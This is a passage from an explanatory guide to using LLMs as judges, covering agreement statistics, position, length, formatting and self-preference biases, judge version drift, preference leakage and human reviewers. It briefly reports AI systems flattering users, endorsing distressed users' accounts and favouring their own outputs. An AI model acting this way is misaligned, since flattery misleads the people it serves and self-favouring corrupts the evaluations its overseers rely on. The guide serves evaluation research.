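κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.81 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.53.

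A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that passes everything gets 0. For graded scales, *Autorubric* (2026) uses a weighted kappa, which treats scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5.

Kappa depends on the mix of acceptable and unacceptable answers as well as on the judge. The shop's judge passes 90% of acceptable answers (its sensitivity) and fails 60% of unacceptable ones (its specificity). If the assistant improves until 95% of its answers are acceptable and the judge keeps the same two rates, raw agreement rises to 88.5% while kappa falls to 0.29. The team couldn't tell from either number alone that the judge had stayed the same, so sensitivity and specificity are worth reporting alongside them.

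### From MT-Bench to a test of 21 judges

Zheng and colleagues introduced the idea that LLM judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Their test, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human verdicts 85% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 81%.

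Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated the exercise in spring 2026 with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. For example, a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible verdicts (A, B or tie). But correcting the 85% for chance only lowers it to (0.85 − 0.33)/0.67 ≈ 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the 85% leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. Zheng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Including ties lowered GPT-4's agreement with people from 85% to 66%, and correcting the 66% for chance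 gives (0.66 − 0.33)/0.67 ≈ 0.49. So roughly half of the gap comes from ties and half from the correction for chance.

With ties included, people agreed with each other only 63% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.45 by the same calculation. A judge's kappa of 0.48, though low, is therefore about as good as could be expected on questions where people's tastes differ. Yang and colleagues compared judges with people directly on two other datasets. On questions from TechQA, a technical-support dataset, the best judge had a kappa of 0.62, against 0.56 between people. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the best judge reached 0.75 and people 0.92, so that judge could still improve.

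Judges' rankings also changed sharply between tests. JudgeBench contains 350 questions whose answers are objectively right or wrong. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where its kappa was 0.28. MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. The 21 judges were so close together on MT-Bench that small differences can change their ranks a lot, but on JudgeBench kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The researchers switched off or limited the judges' reasoning where they could, and the same models might do better with it on. Even so, a high rank on a preference test like MT-Bench is weak evidence that a judge will catch an error such as a wrong refund deadline.

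### What a judge cannot see

A judge normally works only from its prompt and what it learned in training. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that these can lack the evidence a verdict needs. If the shop's assistant writes "I've issued your refund", only the order system shows whether it did. The survey covers judges that can use tools to check such claims, but finds that their advantage over ordinary judges is uneven on existing tests.

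Kumar and colleagues measured how much worse LLM judges perform when context is missing. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant had retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give enough information. In three attempts, a judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it. When the researchers added the passages, the same judge noted that one passage gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

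The pattern held on 1,100 claims that people had checked against source documents. Three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents, barely above chance, and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, but the judges' accuracy barely differed in either condition. For the shop, adding the help page to the prompt is a much better use of money than buying a stronger judge.

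The judge does not need the full source. In another of the researchers' tests, giving it only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text, let it find 98% as many errors as the full source did, with slightly more false alarms. The text's relevance matters more than its quantity. When the researchers supplied the source for a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Giving the judge whatever the assistant retrieved can also hide errors. If the assistant retrieved last year's refund policy, a judge with the same page will approve last year's deadline.

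Some errors are beyond the judge's ability even with the right context. A judge that can't work out a partial refund will accept a wrong total, and asking it again rarely helps because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that a small judge was right 46.3% of the time on a difficult test, and 48.2% of the time when the verdict was the majority of five votes. A consistent judge can still be biased. In Norman and colleagues' study, one of the most repeatable judges had the strongest tendency to prefer answers because of their position.

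Other problems appear only over many conversations. An assistant might offer a discount to every customer who complains. Each offer looks reasonable on its own, but together they cost the shop money and teach customers to complain. A judge that grades one conversation at a time cannot detect this pattern. A team could ask it to look for patterns in a batch of conversations, which might reveal the discounts, but the prompt still would not show whether customers came back.

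### Judges trained on older models

Some teams fine-tune their own judge, which can make a small, cheap model as accurate as a large one. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how well such judges work as the models they grade improve. They trained judges on maths answers from older, weaker models, such as Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones, such as Gemma 3 12B. Each test paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model.

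All nine combinations of judge and training method did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on newer answers improved accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The drop probably came mainly from the mismatch between the newer answers and the judges' original training data, rather than from stronger models making subtler mistakes, because eight of the nine retrained judges did better on the newer answers than on the older ones.

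Almost all the judges also did 2 to 10 points worse on questions that were not in their training data. If the shop trains a judge on this year's tickets, then replaces the model behind its assistant, and customers start asking about new products, it should expect the judge to lose some accuracy from both changes.

### Changing the judge's version

Provider updates are a different problem, affecting teams that rent a general-purpose judge. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges grade student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. Scores shifted in all five pairs, in one case by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that changed judges between terms could have mistaken that shift for a sharp decline in its students' writing.

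The direction of the shift is hard to predict. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive model versions grade the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on a small reference set and by 0.73 on a larger one. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments on each one, so reading its explanations would not have revealed the problem. Newer versions are not reliably more accurate either. Yang and colleagues found no significant gain between successive releases of MiniMax's models.

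Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways a new version of a judge can differ from the old one. If it is uniformly stricter or more lenient, the team can adjust its scores. If it ranks answers differently, the team has to regrade the old answers. If it no longer separates good answers from bad, the team should not use it. Zhang and Yang propose testing for all three before switching, with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples. They treat it as a warning sign if more than half of the scores are identical, but this test needs changing for pass/fail judges. The shop's judge passes 75% of answers when it is working normally, so the team should check instead whether it still tells known good answers from known bad ones.

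Suppose the provider updates the shop's judge after the team has graded six of its 12 checkpoints, and the new version passes 3% fewer answers. The later checkpoints will look worse even if they are just as good. Fixing the version in advance helps, but that version may not stay available. One of Sunkavalli's judges became unavailable halfway through the study. Saving the answers is safer, because the team can then regrade all 24,000 for $240. The 200 human ratings, which cost $1,000, also remain valid, so the team only has to run the new judge on those answers, for $2, and recalculate its sensitivity, specificity and kappa. The same applies whenever somebody edits the judge's prompt.

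## Position, length, style and self-preference bias in LLM judges

The shop's judge passes 90% of acceptable answers and fails 60% of unacceptable ones, but these rates don't show whether its mistakes favour some checkpoints over others.

Researchers have mostly studied four biases in LLM judges. Position bias favours an answer because it comes first or second in the prompt, so it arises only when the judge compares answers side by side. Length bias favours longer answers whatever their quality. Style bias favours one way of presenting the same content, such as markdown (typed symbols that produce headings, bullet points and bold text). Self-preference bias favours answers from the judge model or closely related models.

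### The first tests, 2023–24

Zheng and colleagues tested for three of these four biases in 2023. To measure position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of cases, partly because that answer was labelled "Assistant A". Renaming the assistants reduced that share to 11.2%.

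"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested length bias on 23 answers containing numbered lists. GPT-4 reworded each list and inserted the new version before the original, so a list of five items became ten with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 8.7% of the time.

The evidence on self-preference was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers drew no conclusion. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models could recognise their own outputs, that better recognition went with stronger self-preference, and that fine-tuning increased both.

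### Position bias in three studies from 2026

Norman and colleagues measured position and length bias in their 21 judges on natural pairs, meaning answers that different models gave to the same question. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges, mostly on pairs written to isolate one bias at a time. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared 12 judges with human annotators on 2,205 natural pairs in seven languages. Three judges appear in all three studies.

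| Judge | Position, MT-Bench (21-judge study) | Position, seven languages | Length correlation, MT-Bench (21-judge study) | Lean towards padded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | +0.01 | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | +0.19 | 0.0011 | +0.44 |

The two position columns use different scales. Norman and colleagues report how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%. Their highest figure, 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, means that the answer in one position won about 69% of the time. Mikhailov and colleagues subtract the share of verdicts for the second answer from the share for the first, so the same bias produces a figure about twice as large. On that scale, Llama's 0.057 would be about 0.11, still below the 0.19 in the multilingual study.

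Soumik found position bias of at most 0.04 in all five judges and called it negligible, but the test used identical answers, which are easy to recognise as a tie. The judges in Zheng and colleagues' study also rated identical answers a tie every time, but were heavily biased when the answers were merely similar. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Soumik's five judges, scored 0.125 on natural pairs in the 21-judge study.

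Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges, on average, favoured the first answer on every criterion and in every language. The average bias was +0.06 for naturalness and +0.20 for relevance. Most of this bias came from smaller and older judges. Seven of the 12 judges scored between +0.13 and +0.48, while the other five, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, scored between −0.07 and +0.01.

A judge with a position bias score near zero can still change many verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the score. In the 21-judge study, MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18.1% of pairs. Flips can be more common on harder questions. GPT-4o-mini changed 12.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38.0% on the harder JudgeBench, though Claude Opus 4.6 changed 3.8% on MT-Bench and only 2.2% on JudgeBench.

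The direction of the bias can also depend on the layout of the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles of similar length. When the judges had to choose a winner, they picked the same position in both orders of the summaries on 24% to 53% of pairs. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, they favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and the second when the article came after them. If the shop moves its help page from the top of the judge's prompt to the bottom, it should measure position bias again.

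### What natural and padded pairs can show about length

The results on length look contradictory. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most about 0.01 for every judge, and concluded that length bias had become much less of a practical concern. Soumik had the judges compare short answers, averaging 64 words, with versions padded to an average of 178 words without new facts. The score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error can be as large as ±0.27, so only the first two scores clearly differ from zero.

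Comparing an answer with a padded version of itself can show that length itself causes a judge's preference, because the content stays nearly the same. A correlation between length and preference across natural pairs cannot show this, because better answers are often longer simply by containing more. Even an unbiased judge could therefore show a positive correlation, and a judge biased against length could show none.

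Natural pairs, however, show how much length matters in the comparisons a team makes. In those pairs, one answer is often plainly better, and it is rare for one to be nearly three times as long as the other. The answers in padded pairs differ in little besides length, so even a weak length preference can decide the verdict. This may explain how Llama 3.3 70B can have a correlation of 0.0011 and a lean of +0.44.

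Suppose the shop's judge has the same bias toward longer replies as Llama, but only when two replies are about equally good. It would then pick the longer reply in 72% of those close pairs instead of 50%. If a fifth of all pairs are that close, the wordier checkpoint's overall win rate rises by 4.4 points, which could easily change which checkpoint the team keeps.

Even so, correlations this close to zero are surprising. A judge that picked the longer answer 60% of the time would show a correlation of roughly 0.2 between being longer and winning, while a correlation of 0.01 corresponds to about 50.5%. Before Zarei and colleagues controlled the length of their summaries, the longer one won 74% of decided comparisons. The correlation was +0.25, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Different questions may explain part of the gap. But the 21-judge study didn't compare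 its judges with people, so it can't show whether they gave length too much weight, too little or the right amount.

Mikhailov and colleagues made that comparison and found that judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%, so people shared most of the preference. Ten of the 12 judges favoured length more than people did. For overall quality, the judges' excess over people was −0.2 points when the lengths differed by less than a quarter and +9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long. This fits the padded-pair results, which also involved large differences in length. The method can't detect a length bias that people and judges share.

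A judge that simply penalised length would sometimes favour incomplete answers. Soumik also cut 25 full answers from an average of 485 words to 182, and the judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. The shop's judge likewise needs to prefer "5 days for approval, then up to 10 for the bank" to "5 days", because the shorter answer leaves out the bank's processing time.

### Formatting

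Style bias was the largest bias Soumik measured. The judges compared the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and each version appeared first in half of the comparisons. The bias towards markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only +0.10 for GPT-4o.

A judge's preference for markdown is reasonable if readers also find it clearer. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o picked it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to settle the question, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The bias also varied by subject. Claude always preferred markdown in maths answers, where headings and steps may help, but had no preference in creative writing.

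The simplest remedy is to remove the formatting from both answers before judging, but showing the judge what the customer will see is better. If the shop's chat window doesn't display markdown, the customer will see asterisks instead of bold text, and a judge that rewards markdown will favour the checkpoint whose replies look worst.

### Showing both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to call the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Zheng and colleagues counted an answer as the winner only if the judge preferred it both times, and counted any disagreement as a tie. The second call doubles the cost, to $480 for comparing all 12 of the shop's checkpoints with the version in service.

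Soumik measured the rule's effect on two datasets. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, the rule raised all five judges' agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points, but only the largest gain was statistically significant. LLMBar is a set of adversarial pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. On this dataset, the rule lowered accuracy for all five judges, including GPT-4o, which fell from 73.4% to 62.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell from 83.5% to 76.0%.

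The difference comes from how the two datasets treat ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons a tie, while most of the judges did so only 3% or 4% of the time, so some of the extra ties were correct. On LLMBar every tie is an error. Suppose a judge's verdict on 15% of LLMBar pairs depends on the order of the answers. A single call in random order would get about half of those pairs right, so turning them all into ties lowers the judge's accuracy by about 7.5 points.

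This loss matters when the team needs a verdict on each pair. It disappears in a win rate that counts a tie as half a win for each side, and a constant bias towards one position largely cancels out too. The team can make fewer judge calls by calling the judge once per request and choosing the order at random. This turns the position bias into noise, which shrinks as the number of requests grows.

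Giving judges a better way to handle close pairs can also make them change their verdicts less often when the answers are swapped. Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option and had the judge assess each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations of judge and layout. Lower disagreement shows only that the judge is more consistent, since a judge that always answered "Equal" would never disagree with itself. A team therefore also has to check how often the judge picks the better answer.

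### Adjusting the win rate for length

Another approach leaves the verdicts alone and estimates what they would have been if both answers had been equally long. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced this method for AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the calculation as a logistic regression with three terms: the model, the difference in length and the instruction. In simplified form,

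log(p/(1 − p)) = θ + φℓ + δₓ,

where p is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline's, θ is the model's advantage over the baseline, ℓ is the difference in length on a suitable scale, φ is the effect of length and δₓ allows for the instruction x. After fitting the regression, the program sets ℓ to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

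Suppose the shop fits this to a checkpoint whose replies are typically one unit longer than the deployed version's. If θ = 0.1, φ = 0.4 and δₓ is ignored, the predicted win rate is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 62.2%. With ℓ set to zero, it falls to 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)) = 52.5%, so most of the checkpoint's apparent lead was associated with length.

The adjustment brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on people's votes between anonymous models' answers on a website. According to *RainbowPO*, the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.98. The adjustment also made it harder for models to raise their scores by writing more, and it requires no extra calls to the judge.

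However, it can remove real quality along with the bias. If the longer checkpoint wins because it explains the bank transfer, φ will absorb part of that advantage. Arena acknowledges the same problem in its style adjustment, giving the example of an answer that is both longer and better because it explains its reasoning. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* argues that length affects win rates through the amount of information in an answer. Its alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares answers of matching length, as *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) explains.

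Zarei and colleagues instead fixed the length when generating the summaries. A program counted the words in each summary and sent it back to the model until it was within 10% of the target. The longer summary's share of wins fell from 74% to 57%, with an average length gap of about one word. Fixing the length makes sense for summaries with a word limit. For a support assistant, it would mean testing a different product from the one customers will use, because choosing how much to write is part of the assistant's task.

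Similar corrections exist for judges that score one answer at a time. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it. This raised the performance of 33 reward models (models trained to score answers) on the RewardBench test by an average of 3.11 points. This method too can remove differences in quality that correlate with length.

### Rubrics and reasoning

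Teams often try to reduce bias by changing the judge's instructions. Soumik compared a minimal prompt with three alternatives: a rubric of five criteria, a request to reason step by step, and a combination of the two with the answers shown in both orders. The figures below are the shares of MT-Bench verdicts that matched human verdicts.

| Judge | Minimal prompt | Rubric | Reasoning | Rubric, reasoning and both orders |
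|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The rubric alone made little difference. The combination helped three judges and barely changed the other two. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement of any judge, at about $0.001 per comparison, while Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $0.015. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the finding that a cheap judge can match expensive ones will probably hold longer than the ranking. On LLMBar, the combination lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%, partly because of the tie rule, while reasoning alone raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%.

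Higher agreement with people did not mean less bias. Reasoning reduced the bias towards markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the bias towards padded answers increased under the combined prompt for four of the five judges, including GPT-4o (from −0.04 to +0.28) and Llama (from +0.44 to +0.56). The samples are small, but a team that chooses its prompt only by agreement with people could end up with a judge that favours padding more than before.

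Mikhailov and colleagues found less benefit from written reasons. When judges assessed all criteria in one call, asking for reasons raised their average score for matching human verdicts by 1.4 points out of 100. Much of that gain came from three weak judges that had often failed to give a readable verdict, and six of the other nine got worse. When judges assessed each criterion in a separate call, asking for reasons lowered the average by 1.5 points.

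Reading an LLM judge's explanations won't necessarily reveal a bias, because an explanation can be coherent even when the order of the answers determined the verdict. In a sample of explanations for wrong verdicts, readers could identify the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct verdict from only 2%.

### Panels of judges

If judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote would remove most of them. In practice, they tend to make the same ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how far nine judges' errors coincided and found an average correlation of 0.391. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent votes gives

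k/(1 + (k − 1)r) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

Mikhailov and colleagues also found that panels didn't beat the best single judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.4, a majority vote of the five best judges 48.9, and a vote of all 12 judges 45.7. On 8.9% of comparisons, the five best judges gave the same verdict and the human annotators disagreed with it. Judges from the same family agreed with each other about as much as judges from different families, so mixing providers may do little to reduce shared errors.

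A nine-judge panel would raise the shop's bill for grading 24,000 answers from $240 to $2,160. If the team suspects a particular bias, such as the first judge preferring its own answers, adding a second judge that is unlikely to share that bias is a better use of money.

### Self-preference or a better answer?

A judge that prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that ordinary win rates cannot separate these explanations. To isolate the bias, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold" score, a stand-in for the answer's true quality, from the score the judge gives its own answer. *UDA* (2025) found on one test that judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below other judges' ratings to 90% above them.

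Comparing a judge's votes with the correct verdicts can still overstate self-preference. A model that can't answer a question may also be unable to recognise a good answer to it, and may therefore vote for a bad answer regardless of who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They measured how often a judge voted for its own answer when that answer was wrong or inferior, then replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model and measured again. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates.

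On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time. This was 23.3 points more often than it voted for other models' wrong answers, which served as the control, so about two thirds of the apparent self-preference was an inability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On a set of maths problems, it voted for its own wrong answers 21.4% of the time, 3.8 points less often than for other models'. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. That share was larger for open-ended tasks than for maths, and asking the judge to reason first reduced it in some cases but increased it in others.

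The multilingual study suggests that self-preference can still matter where quality is partly a matter of taste. Mikhailov and colleagues compared each judge's preference for related models with the preferences of people and unrelated judges. In nine of the 12 pairings of judge and related model, the judge's preference was higher by 5.2 to 11.0 points. The excess averaged 5.7 points for overall quality and 1.7 for safety. Judges did not consistently favour models from their own family. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0.

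The shop should keep model names and labels such as "our new version" out of the judge's prompt, which takes no extra work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task with no correct answer and found no self-preference when the judge wasn't told which model had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

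### When the judge also wrote the training data

Removing names doesn't help if the fine-tuned model has learned the judge's style. Suppose the shop had a large model draft thousands of example replies, fine-tuned its assistant on them, then used that large model as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the same small model on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the fine-tuned models two at a time.

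The leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own "student" exceeds the two judges' average win rate for that student, as a percentage of that average. The final score is the mean over both students. If one judge gives its student a 62% win rate and the other gives the same student 38%, the average is 50% and the excess is 12/50, or 24%. For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Both large scores involved Gemini, so the size of the problem depends on the models.

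The follow-up tests used GPT-4o and Gemini, which showed a strong effect. The results are therefore more useful for identifying riskier arrangements than for estimating the typical size of the effect.

| Relationship or training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model fine-tuned on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% |
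| A model from another series by the same company wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose between pairs of answers for preference training | 5.2% |

The score rose with the share of the judge's answers in the training data, with no safe threshold. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier trained to do so identified the right student 82.4% of the time, so the training left detectable traces. Rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting reduced it to 9.8%. The effect was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths.

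The shop is most at risk from this bias when it compares the new assistant with the version in service, because only the new one benefits if it alone learned from the judge's replies. The bias may affect the 12 checkpoints more equally, since they all come from the same training run, though later checkpoints could benefit more if they have absorbed more of the judge's style. To guard against this, the shop could regrade the saved answers with a judge from an unrelated family, which would cost another $240.

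Where no unrelated judge is good enough, correcting the scores appears to work better than instructing the judge to be fair. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on pairs of answers with human verdicts, measuring the gap between how often GPT-4 wrongly chose its student's answer and how often it wrongly rejected it. The gap was 17.8 points with the ordinary prompt, 18.3 with a prompt meant to reduce the bias and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Adjusting the judge's output using a held-out set reduced it to 7.3.

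## What human review adds and where it errs

Held-out human verdicts can correct an LLM judge only if those verdicts are sound. Their quality depends on who the reviewers are and which of three review jobs they do, since each job catches different faults.

### Rating, comparing and reading

In structured rating, a reviewer grades one answer at a time against written criteria. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts graded six models' answers to 413 management questions. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as reasoning and knowledge of local rules, and marked 5 to 10 specific requirements as hit, partial or miss. In *AI Evals*, a guide for engineers, Husain and Shankar prefer pass/fail ratings to five-point scales because raters differ on what separates a 3 from a 4 and often default to the middle score.

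Translation evaluators use a finer version called Multidimensional Quality Metrics. The annotator highlights the faulty words, picks an error category such as mistranslation, omission or style, and marks the error as minor or major. A common weighting is 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. In the kettle reply, a reviewer would highlight "in your account within 5 days" as a major accuracy error. Because each error's location and type are recorded, the shop could count refund-timing errors separately for each checkpoint.

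In blind pairwise comparison, the reviewer sees two answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The resulting win rate doesn't show whether either answer is good enough. Reviewers can also rank more than two answers. On 33 of the EuroExec questions, the answers included one written by a human expert, which reviewers ranked first 74% of the time.

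In open-ended reading, the reviewer reads whole conversations, including the records the assistant looked up, and notes anything that went wrong without filling in a form. Sorting and counting the notes produces a list of faults, including some that nobody had thought to look for. Husain and Shankar give the example of a support agent that correctly hands refund requests to a person, but in a way that frustrates customers. A reviewer grading only "follows the refund policy" would pass it. They advise writing the detailed rubric after reading some conversations, because people's idea of a good answer changes as they read more. Similar open-ended testing led OpenAI's expert testers to sense that something was wrong with the flattering GPT-4o update.

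### Specialists, lay raters and judges on the same answers

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares three communication experts, a group of crowdworkers and three LLMs as judges of 200 text conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. Each group answered 21 questions about the supporter's replies. The table shows weighted kappas across these questions.

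| Who is compared | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of experts | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the median expert rating | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Crowdworkers and the median expert rating | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

The paper also gives the crowdworkers' median as 0.20 in one place, but its figures for the individual questions give 0.33.

On the median question, the judge was as good as an expert. It did best at recognising when the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, which is easy to see in the text. Its lowest score, 0.17, was for recognising replies that dismiss the other person's feelings, where pairs of experts reached 0.35 to 0.51. A shop with angry customers needs to catch those replies, and an average over all the criteria would hide the low score. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a medical judge against physicians separately for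 each criterion. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) suggests buying more human ratings for the criteria on which the judge predicts them poorly.

The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. When one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts called it dismissive. One crowdworker agreed, but three others called it validating, encouraging or understanding. Training may help a little, since crowdworkers with an hour of training scored 0.37 to 0.70 on their three questions, against a median of 0.26 on the other 18, though they also had a simpler rating scale.

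*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness with newer models. Two clinically trained raters, 94 members of the public and two LLM judges assessed GPT-5.6's replies to distressed Reddit posts. They looked for behaviours including endorsement, which means agreeing with the user's account of what happened and who was to blame. A majority vote of about three lay raters missed 12 of the 30 instances that both trained raters had marked. These were probably the clearest instances, because the trained raters' own kappa for endorsement was only 0.40. The two LLM judges had kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 with the trained raters' average.

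The lay raters' helpfulness ratings didn't reveal the problem either. GPT-5.6 gave more endorsement when told to answer as a close friend than when told to answer as a therapist, but the average ratings were similar, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4 respectively. In the shop's case, the assistant could agree with a customer that the courier must have thrown the parcel. The customer might like the reply, but the shop might then have to deal with an unfounded complaint.

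Lay ratings can still help measure how a reply feels to its recipient. For nine of Kumar's questions, the people who had received the support also rated it. On six of them, the crowdworkers agreed with the recipients more closely than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. However, the crowdworkers and recipients may have agreed because both rated generously. The shop could reasonably use lay raters to judge whether a reply sounds kind, but it needs someone who handles refunds to judge whether the reply is right.

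Specialists also catch errors in technical subjects that LLM judges miss. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), medical experts and an LLM judge graded the same answers using matching guidelines, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.649. The experts focused on errors that mattered clinically or linguistically. The judge relied more on overlap with the reference answer and often missed contextual errors or errors on points outside the question.

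### When experts disagree

Expert reviewers can also disagree with one another. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three human raters assessed whether 50 answers handled uncertainty appropriately, and they accepted 52%, 54% and 70%. Four LLM judges accepted 14 to 32 percentage points more than the strictest rater, or about 66% to 84%. The strictest LLM judge was therefore more lenient than two of the raters and slightly stricter than the third. If release required 60% acceptance, the model would pass only under the most lenient human rater.

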